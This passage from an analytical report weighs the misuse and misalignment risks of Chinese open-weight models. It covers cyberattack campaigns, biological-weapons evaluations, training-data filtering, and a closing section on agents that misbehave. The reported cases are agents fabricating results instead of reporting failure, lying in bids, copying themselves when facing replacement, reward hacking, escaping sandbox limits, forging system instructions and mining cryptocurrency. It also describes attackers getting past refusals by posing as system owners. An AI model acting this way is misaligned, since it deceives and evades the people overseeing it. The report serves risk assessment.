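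At present, however, the strongest open models are Chinese. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and GLM-5.3 has since overtaken it. Once refusals are removed, a weaker Western model helps an attacker less than a stronger Chinese one. What an attacker can download today therefore depends more on the decisions of Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek than on those of Western developers. A single release from an American company could change that, and the case for testing before release would then apply just as strongly to that company.

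### Defenders benefit as well

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic concedes this about GLM-5.3, and its researchers told the browser's maintainer about the flaws the model found. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that a security firm recommended GLM-5.2 for defensive work, and that the model cost roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The lower cost may allow some small companies to do defensive work they couldn't otherwise afford.

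Weak refusals can even help defenders, as they did when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. If Z.ai trained its next model to refuse far more cyber requests, honest users of the ordinary version would lose some of that help, but criminals with altered copies would be unaffected. This is a good reason not to judge an open model by its refusal rate.

The benefit to defenders is a weaker argument for releasing the weights at once. Through its Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities while the model remained closed to the public. The drawback is that Anthropic decided who took part. A developer could get much of the benefit of both approaches by giving a wide range of defenders early access and publishing the weights later, if at all. Z.ai did this on a small scale for two weeks.

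How much defenders benefit also depends on the kind of danger. Software maintainers can often fix a flaw within days of its discovery and send the fix to millions of machines. Nobody can make people immune to a new pathogen that quickly. A model that helped attackers and defenders equally would therefore be much more dangerous in biology than in cybersecurity.

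## Experiments on help with biological weapons

Biology offers the clearest path from misuse of an AI model to a global catastrophe, because a pathogen can spread far beyond where it is released. Successful biological attacks have been very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that this is partly because people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise. The worry is that AI could provide that expertise.

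Researchers test whether models help with biological weapons in four main ways. A knowledge test shows whether a model has the relevant information, and a refusal test shows whether an ordinary user can get it. In a planning task, a person works with the model to write a plan, which experts then grade. In a laboratory trial, people try to do the work by hand. Each method addresses a question that the previous one leaves open. A model may refuse to give information it has, its advice may be too hard for a beginner to use, and a good plan may fail in the laboratory. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that writes many of the standard tests, has shifted from testing whether models know biology to testing whether they add to people's ability to do harm.

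Chinese open models have now taken tests of the first three kinds. No laboratory trial of one appears to have been published.

### What Chinese models know

The newest results are in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an American competitor. The report compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve other open models, eight of them Chinese. The table shows results from four tests made up of written questions.

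| What the test covers | Expert reference score | Best Chinese model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52% |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 60.7% (GLM-5.2) | 61% |

The best Chinese models scored well above the expert baselines, even though the experts in at least two of the tests answered only questions in their own fields. Except on the research problems, a model got credit only if it picked every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

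But a user doesn't automatically gain a model's knowledge. On an earlier version of the virology test, leading experts averaged 22% and recent models working alone scored 55–61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices who took the test with AI help scored 28%, about half the models' score. They also outscored the experts, but that clearly doesn't mean they had the experts' skill in virology.

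Refusal tests add little to an assessment of the risk from open models. None of the Chinese models scored above 35.9% on the requests that a model should refuse in *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that separates catastrophic requests from legitimate but exploitable research. Even a much higher score would not stop someone who had altered a copy to remove its refusals. Refusals also may not track danger well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a benchmark in which a model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its protein designs were.

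Reflection also had the models work as agents on computer tasks with DNA sequences. Kimi K3 scored highest, at 46.2%, on a test of whether an agent could get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. This test is closer to real misuse than a written question is, but it used only ten sequences, AI models did the grading, and nobody ordered any DNA.

### A planning trial with Kimi K3

For its planning trial, Reflection recruited people with no scientific education and gave Beam to ten of them and Kimi K3 to ten others. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only the model. An expert graded each plan against 14 criteria.

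The Kimi K3 users averaged 6.6 points and the Beam users 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and the other nine averaged about 1.1. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and it might partly reflect Beam's greater tendency to refuse.

The trial is too weak to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. It had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure uplift, and ten people per model are too few to show how often a novice would do well. Averages are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since one competent plan could matter more than nine useless ones. On the other hand, nobody tested whether the 56-point plan would work. The experts had deliberately left several key requirements out of the grading criteria to keep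 the criteria from being dangerous, so a plan could score well and still be missing something essential.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on novices. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the procedures, and the people assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

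Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Growing cells was the task with enough successes to compare, and people who used the models more did no better at it. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

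This was not clear evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group completed the sequence that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI having no effect or even reducing success, but makes a very large effect unlikely. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

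These results apply to American models from mid-2025. Participants could use only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, so their access was somewhat like having an open model of the same ability. According to Hindustan Times, the three companies had tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models could help people with little scientific background make biological weapons. The trial suggests that such models gave novices modest help at most.

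Chinese open models have probably passed that level since, because GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2 in CAISI's tests, and GPT-5.2 came out four months after the trial ended. A newer model might give fewer plausible but wrong answers, which were one of the participants' main problems. But it might not help participants who lacked manual skill rather than information. Only a new trial could show which of these matters more.

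Experts disagree about how much the need for practical skill protects against biological attacks. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that laboratory skill can't be written down. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, stresses in *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information is only a small step, because an attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. The trial supports her view for untrained people. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so participants may have had an easier task than a real attacker would. But Hong and colleagues point out that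 trained users can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. A biologist with bad intentions might therefore gain more from a model than a beginner would, which the trial could not measure.

### Added harm over models already public

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer may ask how much more an attacker could do with it than with the best models already available to download. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, focused on this question. In that study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They trained away nearly all of the model's refusals, then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

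The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on three of four in-house biology tests and one point better on the fourth. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Chinese models provided the comparison with what was already public:

| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with Chinese open models |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | About equal to Kimi K2 |
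| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Within the margin of error of R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Clearly better than all three |

On SecureBio's tests, the altered versions of gpt-oss beat R1-0528 by about three to five points. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. They had not given the Chinese models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and therefore overestimated the risk gpt-oss would add. All of these models are now old, and the biology skills of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can't be inferred from the study.

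This reasoning is sound for a single release, since withholding a model prevents very little if attackers can already download an equally useful one. But the risk can accumulate when many developers reason this way in turn. Suppose each treats a gain of up to three points on some test as immaterial. The first release raises the best public score from 40 to 43, the next developer compares its model with 43, and after ten such releases the best score is 70, even though no release was much more dangerous than what was already public. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend that developers consider the total risk as well as the added risk.

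The models used for comparison change as new ones are released. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged an open release unlikely to add to the risk of chemical or biological catastrophe because the model scored no higher than similar open models, including gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. By November 2026, Reflection was justifying Beam by comparison with Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and other open models. Beam got the highest score of all 13 models on the dangerous-pathogen test, beating GLM-5.2 by 0.3 points. This difference could easily be chance, but a long series of releases could each be justified despite a similarly small increase. A model can also add risk without scoring higher if it is easier to run, and Reflection says Beam needs a quarter to a third as much computing as many comparable models.

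In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI's approach for relying on a "moving target" and on the company's own judgement. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

The lack of safety work in China therefore affects Western releases too. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so a Chinese company that publishes a model without testing its biology skills also raises the level of ability that Western developers can match while still calling their models harmless. Better testing in China would slow this process only if bad results sometimes led a company to hold a model back. A more direct solution would be a fixed limit on biological ability that no open release may exceed, whatever is already public. This would work only if the leading open developers in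 both countries kept to it.

### Removing hazardous knowledge before training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the text used to train a set of small models. A program first flagged documents that contained certain keywords. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, or 8–9% of the total. In another, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and put back those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

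The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, but the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best post-training methods withstood. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where an attacker can recover it, whereas an attacker with a filtered model has to find good material and teach it from the beginning. Preparing one research dataset of this kind, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

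The results have important limits, because the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, and a search tool might also supply it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the model adds less in that case, because the person could have searched without it. None of the defences they tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

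OpenAI had less success with filtering. It cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a similar model, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving the data may leave enough documents on each topic for a model to learn it. The result suggests that mild filtering achieves little, which is consistent with the finding that thorough filtering works.

Filtering is less promising for cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas hacking draws heavily on general programming and problem-solving. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, it improved only slightly. Most of its failures came from things like managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. Developers work hard to fix such weaknesses in every agent they sell, and fixing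 them also makes a model better at hacking. Filtering early training data also wouldn't prevent a model from gaining skills later through practice, as GLM-5.3 did.

No major Chinese developer appears to have reported filtering hazardous biology out of its training data. Their models' high scores on biology tests don't prove that none has done so, because gpt-oss also beat the expert reference on the dangerous-pathogen test despite OpenAI's filtering. Western practice is inconsistent too. Some leading developers have mentioned filters, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how well this worked. Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from Beam's training text but put off filtering for particular dangers until future models. Filtering is cheap enough to be a realistic option for Z.ai or Moonshot, but they would have to start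 before training their next base model, because filtering can't remove what an existing model has learned.

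## Field evidence on adoption and recorded attacks

The harm investigators have traced to Chinese models so far is espionage and cybercrime, and the largest known campaigns date from the second half of 2026. Nobody appears to have traced a biological attack to these models.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Downloads are the most common measure of adoption. Stanford HAI reported in December 2025 that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads over the year to August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for American developers. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on the site. The journalists Ding and Anderson still counted Qwen among the most downloaded open model families in November 2026.

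Download counts are an unreliable measure of how many people use a model. They overstate use when a company's servers fetch a model every time they restart, which can add thousands of downloads, and understate it when someone copies one download onto a thousand machines. A download of a small model that runs on a laptop also counts the same as a download of Kimi K3, although the small model matters far less for catastrophic risk.

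Derived models are versions of a model that people other than its developer have retrained and uploaded. About 63% of those that appeared on Hugging Face in September 2025 were built on Chinese models. This suggests that programmers like working with Chinese models, but many derived models have hardly any users, and companies usually keep their own versions private.

Token counts are a closer measure of actual use. OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to many companies' models, found that Chinese open models handled about 13% of its weekly tokens on average in the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Its customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so they probably use Chinese models more than most people do. An agent uses far more tokens than a person asking questions, and the figures exclude models run on private machines.

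There is no good count of companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, but other companies may prefer not to publicize their use. Most of these figures are about a year old, and use has probably grown since. GLM-5.2 climbed OpenRouter's usage charts rapidly after its release in June 2026, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US*.

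Wide adoption matters most for risks to ordinary users, such as the risk from agents that are easy to hijack. It is a poor predictor of misuse risk, because one capable attacker can do great harm with a model that very few people use.

### The attacks in 14 countries

On 29 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The group used ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's defences by attacking it. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX gives that model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides a break-in among several agents. Vapor Panda mostly used a DeepSeek model, along with a second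 commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and 19 American organisations in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear energy. A person chose the targets and set the goals, and the model decided which commands to run. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes two of the break-ins. At a pharmaceutical company, an agent combined two flaws to get into the cloud system, then raised its access to administrator level. At a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file taken from the mail server in 2022, containing keys that probably nobody had changed since. The agent used the keys to pose as an administrator and read people's mail. It then reached the internal network using connection settings from a sent email and another key the operator had supplied.

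The model therefore did a lot of skilled work, but it also benefited from stolen material and a person who stepped in at decision points. Its clearest contribution was speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a person typing commands typically managed up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

The number of successful break-ins is less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company also told a reporter that they had compromised about 140, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence. Nine is the safer minimum, but 140 would be a large number for 11 days.

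Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the logs of an earlier campaign, in which a hacker in China gave DeepSeek a similar job in May 2026. The model searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded published attack code and changed targets when it got stuck, but none of its attacks worked. Unit 42 thinks they came close, and failed because the targets happened not to have the unsafe settings the attacks relied on. The model also accidentally exposed the whole operation by starting a file server in the wrong folder. Working by hand, the same hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems.

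### A similar campaign on a closed model

Chinese-linked attackers had already used a closed American model in much the same way. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be Chinese state-sponsored. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a real security company, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. It also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results and claimed to have login details that didn't work.

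| | GTG-1002 | Vapor Panda |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | October 2026 |
| Model | Claude | Mostly DeepSeek |
| Organisations attacked | About 30 | More than 200 |
| Successful break-ins | A small number | 9 confirmed, perhaps 140 |
| Human role | Chose targets and approved important steps | Chose targets and gave instructions at decision points |
| Outcome | Anthropic banned the accounts and warned victims | Still active when CrowdStrike reported it |

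The two campaigns are too different to show which model is more dangerous, since a year of progress in AI separates them and Vapor Panda had a better tool. But GTG-1002 shows that attackers could have done some of this without any Chinese model. The harm that Chinese models add is therefore smaller than the total harm from attacks that use them.

The difference in the last row of the table matters more. Anthropic could see the attackers' requests and cut them off, even if it took some time to notice. The attackers could then have moved to another model, but they would have had to start again.

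### What attackers look for in a model

Attackers don't seem to be choosing the strongest model available. In an alert of 13 November 2026, the FBI said that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems it had analysed, and that DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper Flash models dominated. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the bureau attributed this to the models' mix of ability, fairly low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when a user described the work as security testing. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 gave similar reasons in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. It had recorded no attacks using the stronger Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

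It is also unclear whether attackers want a model nobody can switch off. The hacker in Unit 42's case used DeepSeek's own online service rather than a private copy, so the company could in principle have watched him and closed his account. He connected to DeepSeek directly but reached the American tools through an intermediary that helped hide his identity. He may not have expected DeepSeek to stop him, or he may have needed the intermediary because American companies restrict access from China. OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of his requests, and the company disabled an account it believes was his before Unit 42 shared its findings.

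This changes the case for better safety work at DeepSeek, because refusals and account bans could inconvenience attackers who still use the company's service. Some would presumably switch to private copies or to other companies that host the same model, but switching would take time and money. DeepSeek also has a chance to catch attackers as long as they find its service convenient.

Some attackers also use several models. The security company Deepwatch describes a suspected Chinese state campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands. TeamT5 also found that one group had used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. Good safeguards on closed models therefore don't stop every attacker from using them, and a Chinese model can be useful in an attack without being essential to it.

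Developers can also make their next models less useful to attackers. Ding and Anderson report that in autumn 2026 Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced offensive cyber skills. Attackers will gradually want better models than the DeepSeek copies they already have, and what they can download will depend on what developers release.

### How investigators come to know which model attackers used

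Most of this evidence comes from cases in which someone could see what the attacker was doing. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their customers' requests for signs of misuse, and they publish some of what they find. DeepSeek could search requests on its own service too, but it does not appear to publish similar reports. Nobody can search the requests that people send to a copy of a model running on their own machine. Company reports therefore make American models look more prominent in crime than they are.

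Reports from security companies have a different bias, toward careless attackers. Unit 42 found its hacker because an agent left his files open to the internet, and TeamT5 relied on scripts and logs it had obtained from attackers. Careful attackers leave less of this evidence. When investigators have only the victim's systems to work from, they often can't tell which model was involved. TeamT5 said that identifying the model wasn't always possible, and CrowdStrike couldn't identify Vapor Panda's second model.

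*keep going bro youve got this*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, examines records that AI tools left on attackers' computers. It reports that refusals did little to stop the attackers, who often just claimed to own the system they were attacking. One attacker whose model refused a task switched to an uncensored model, which did it. But the records came mainly from cloud services, so attackers who switched to a private model early on because of refusals would be less likely to appear in them. Talos therefore probably underestimates how much refusals change attackers' choices.

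The FBI's analysis is the best available evidence on which models attackers prefer, because ARTEX works with both American and Chinese models and the FBI looked at which ones ARTEX users had connected. But the analysis covers only one tool, which was made in China and is popular with Chinese groups. ARTEX is also unusually easy to notice. Microsoft found that it does not conceal itself by default, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework to their* (2026). Attackers who use quieter tools may prefer quite different models.

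Recorded attacks by AI agents are rising quickly. CrowdStrike counted about 45 in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of the increase may come from investigators learning what to look for, but ARTEX has spread to several state groups and to criminals, so the number of actual attacks has likely risen too.

### The cost of running the largest models

Large models need expensive hardware, which limits private misuse. Forkast puts GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters. At one byte each, the model needs 744 GB of memory, which fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips (1,128 GB in total). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1,400 GB even if each were compressed to half a byte, which in practice means two such servers.

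A server of this kind costs several hundred thousand dollars, but attackers can rent one. Anthropic paid about $2 per chip-hour for its experiment on GLM-5.3's refusals. At that price, the hardware would cost:

| Model | Chips | Cost per day | Cost for 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | $384 | About $4,200 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | $768 | About $8,400 |

A government or a successful ransomware gang can easily afford this. The cost would put off many amateurs, who would also need to know how to set up the model. Compression lowers the cost further. A commenter on Hugging Face said GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines, though a copy compressed enough to fit would probably be somewhat less capable.

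Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during one 11-day break-in, an average of nearly 1,500 tokens a second. One server might manage this, because much of the text is repeated and doesn't need processing from scratch each time, but dozens of break-ins at once would need many more chips. Hardware therefore limits the scale of a private operation more than it prevents one.

Using a hosted service is easier for attackers than running a model on their own hardware, since they pay only for what the model processes. Some avoid paying by using stolen access keys, and Amazon found one group that used the AI models it ran this way to search for more keys to steal. High hardware costs push attackers towards hosted services, where a company has a chance to notice them. This advantage for defenders will shrink if smaller models become good enough for attackers' needs, or if criminals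 start renting out private models.

### Defenders who need their own copy

Running a private copy of a model can be just as useful to defenders. After closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its July 2026 breach, the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It used the model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct what happened, find which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says this took hours instead of days.

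The private copy also kept the stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside the company. Special access to an American model, which OpenAI later gave Hugging Face, would have prevented the refusals but would not have provided the same privacy. Hugging Face recommends that defenders prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

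The case is good evidence that a capable open model helps defenders, though an American open model of the same ability would have helped just as much. It doesn't show that Z.ai was right to publish so little safety testing, because testing GLM-5.2 for dangerous capabilities before release would not have made it less useful to Hugging Face.

According to Semafor, Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that whether companies can use Chinese AI safely depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. If an American hospital runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own secure machines, Alibaba doesn't receive its patients' records and can't cut off the service.

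Her argument is convincing on privacy and dependence on a foreign supplier, but less so on faults in the model itself, which come with the weights. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines and still found agents built on them much easier to hijack than agents built on American models. A company that controls the server can add protections, but it has to know that it needs them, and tests published by the developer would help it find out.

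Controlling the server doesn't protect anyone from misuse when the attacker controls it. A criminal with a private copy of GLM-5.2 gets the same privacy that Sacks recommends to honest companies. The criminal's targets bear the risk, and they have no say over which model the criminal uses or where it runs.

### From espionage to catastrophe

The known attacks are serious, but none comes close to a global catastrophe. The FBI linked ARTEX to the theft of personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and to a break-in at a backup service that gave attackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* also reports data theft from three American intelligence agencies and an attack that made the European Commission shut down two staff applications. These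 cases show what ARTEX can do, but they count as harm from Chinese models only if the attackers had connected one to it.

Spies and criminals also have reasons to avoid a catastrophe. Spies want to stay inside a network unnoticed, and extortionists need victims who can pay. Someone who wanted to destroy a power grid would start with similar break-ins, but would then need to understand the equipment and damage it faster than engineers could repair it. The recorded campaigns provide no evidence on whether a Chinese model can help with this second stage.

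The recorded attacks do make one part of a large attack look easier, namely working on many networks at once. A single operator could once work on only a few networks at a time, but Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 in 11 days. If a hostile government already had ways into many power or telecoms companies, AI agents could help it attack them all at once. This is a reason to worry more about states preparing for war than about criminals, but states are also the attackers best able to do without a Chinese open model.

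So far, attackers have used familiar methods. Microsoft said that ARTEX introduces no new techniques, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that such tools are noisy now but may become stealthier. Many of the break-ins relied on old passwords, exposed keys or unpatched software, which defenders know how to fix. An attack that used many unknown flaws at once would be much harder to stop. GLM-5.3 has found such flaws in laboratory tests, but no published investigation appears to have documented criminals using it to find them.

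The lack of a catastrophe so far is only slightly reassuring. If Chinese open models created a 1% chance of one each year, the first year would still have a 99% chance of passing without one, and models able to carry out long attacks have been available for less than a year. Cybercrime is also a poor guide to biological risk, because an attacker who fails to break into one company can try another within seconds, while someone who fails to make a pathogen can't retry that quickly.

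## Tests and incidents involving agents that break their instructions

People intended harm in the attacks that investigators have traced to Chinese models. An agent can also cause damage that nobody asked for by pursuing its task in ways its operator would have forbidden.

### Harm that nobody ordered

Suppose a hospital tells an agent to repair its backup system. If an employee uses the agent to steal patients' records instead, that is misuse. If an outsider hides instructions in an email and the agent follows them, the outsider has hijacked it. Misalignment doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. The agent might fail to repair the system and then fake a record of success, and the hospital would find out months later, when it needed its backups.

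Every copy of an open model has the same weights and therefore much the same faults, but nobody sees all the copies. If people around the world ran 100,000 agents on one model, each agent did ten tasks a day, and one task in a million ended in serious harm, there would be about one accident a day. A company that hosted all the agents would soon notice a pattern. If 10,000 separate operators ran ten agents each, a typical operator would see one accident every 27 years and would probably blame its own setup.

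The developer of a closed model can also add monitoring, correct the model for everyone or withdraw it. Z.ai can publish a better version of GLM-5.3, but it can't make anyone switch. The difference is smaller in practice because many people use open models through hosting companies that could watch for accidents, and most operators eventually want a newer model anyway.

One accident a day does not amount to a global catastrophe unless an agent has access to something critical, many copies fail in the same way at once, or an agent keeps itself running against its operator's wishes. Open release removes one obstacle to the last of these. To copy itself elsewhere, an agent running on an open model could download the weights instead of having to steal them, as an agent running on a closed model would. It would still need suitable hardware.

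### Deception in controlled tests

The widest survey of such behaviour in Chinese models is a September 2026 Reuters review, which appeared in The Straits Times as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. It identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models showed behaviour such as deceiving people, copying themselves or challenging the limits set for them. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

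Most of the cases come from controlled experiments, and researchers designed many of those to provoke failures, so the count doesn't measure how often agents misbehave.

In a March 2026 experiment, researchers from three universities and 360 AI Security Lab had agents bid for simulated contracts. Each agent had a description of what its product could do and what the customer required. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. After the agents learned from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. This rise must refer to a different measure or starting point, because a rate of 84% can't rise by more than 16 points. American models produced similar results, so the experiment is better evidence about agents in general than about Chinese developers.

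In a study closer to ordinary office work, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools, missing files and other obstacles. Agents running on both Chinese and American models guessed at answers, substituted other sources, simulated results or fabricated files instead of reporting failure. This resembles the hospital example on a smaller scale, and an obstacle as simple as a broken tool was enough to produce it. The researchers told Reuters that these were not hallucinations, in which a model invents something and presents it as fact, because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

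Researchers at Fudan University reported the most alarming-sounding experiment in March 2025. They said a system running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct copied itself to another computing environment, without being told to, after it came across information that it was going to be replaced. The experiments also included American and French models, and no system got out onto the wider internet or became impossible to stop.

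Experts who reviewed the cases for Reuters differed in emphasis. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET thought the ingredients for an uncontrolled escape were present. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, did not consider the Chinese examples particularly dangerous at current levels of ability, but expected agents to misbehave more competently as they improve.

### What Chinese developers admit

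Reports from developers' own training runs provide less artificial evidence than experiments built to provoke failure. Alex Colville, an analyst at ASPI, an Australian think tank, reviewed the technical papers that Chinese labs published in 2026 and found that all the labs were struggling with reward hacking. In a well-known early example of the problem, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets, so it circled in a lagoon hitting the same three targets and never finished the race. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that developers can't eliminate reward hacking with patches, because prolonged training towards an imperfect goal will always produce it.

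Today's agents have more ways to cheat. Developers train and test them in sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to be isolated. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek have reported that agents used whatever network access their sandboxes allowed to look for answers outside. DeepSeek, which disclosed the most, said its agents found another way to reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after it had denied them access. They also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down some of the company's internal systems. DeepSeek says it has since tightened its access controls.

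Other companies disclosed less. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems in early testing, but did not mention agents leaving the sandbox to look for answers. MiniMax disclosed reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots but did not discuss sandboxes.

These admissions weaken the suggestion by Huawei's Eric Xu that Chinese developers may be too far behind to see such risks. According to The Korea Times, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in a co-authored paper that agent behaviour can be "untrustworthy".

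The most serious Chinese case on record involves ROME, an agent from a team linked to Alibaba. Its developers said it connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine without instructions, and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped the activity, and Reuters found no evidence that the agent had established itself on the outside machine. The case matters because an agent that could earn money could also rent hardware, though ROME did not come close to doing so.

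Colville found no paper in which a Chinese developer disclosed an agent breaking through a properly secured sandbox or causing a security incident in another organisation's systems.

### The rule that GLM-5.3 broke

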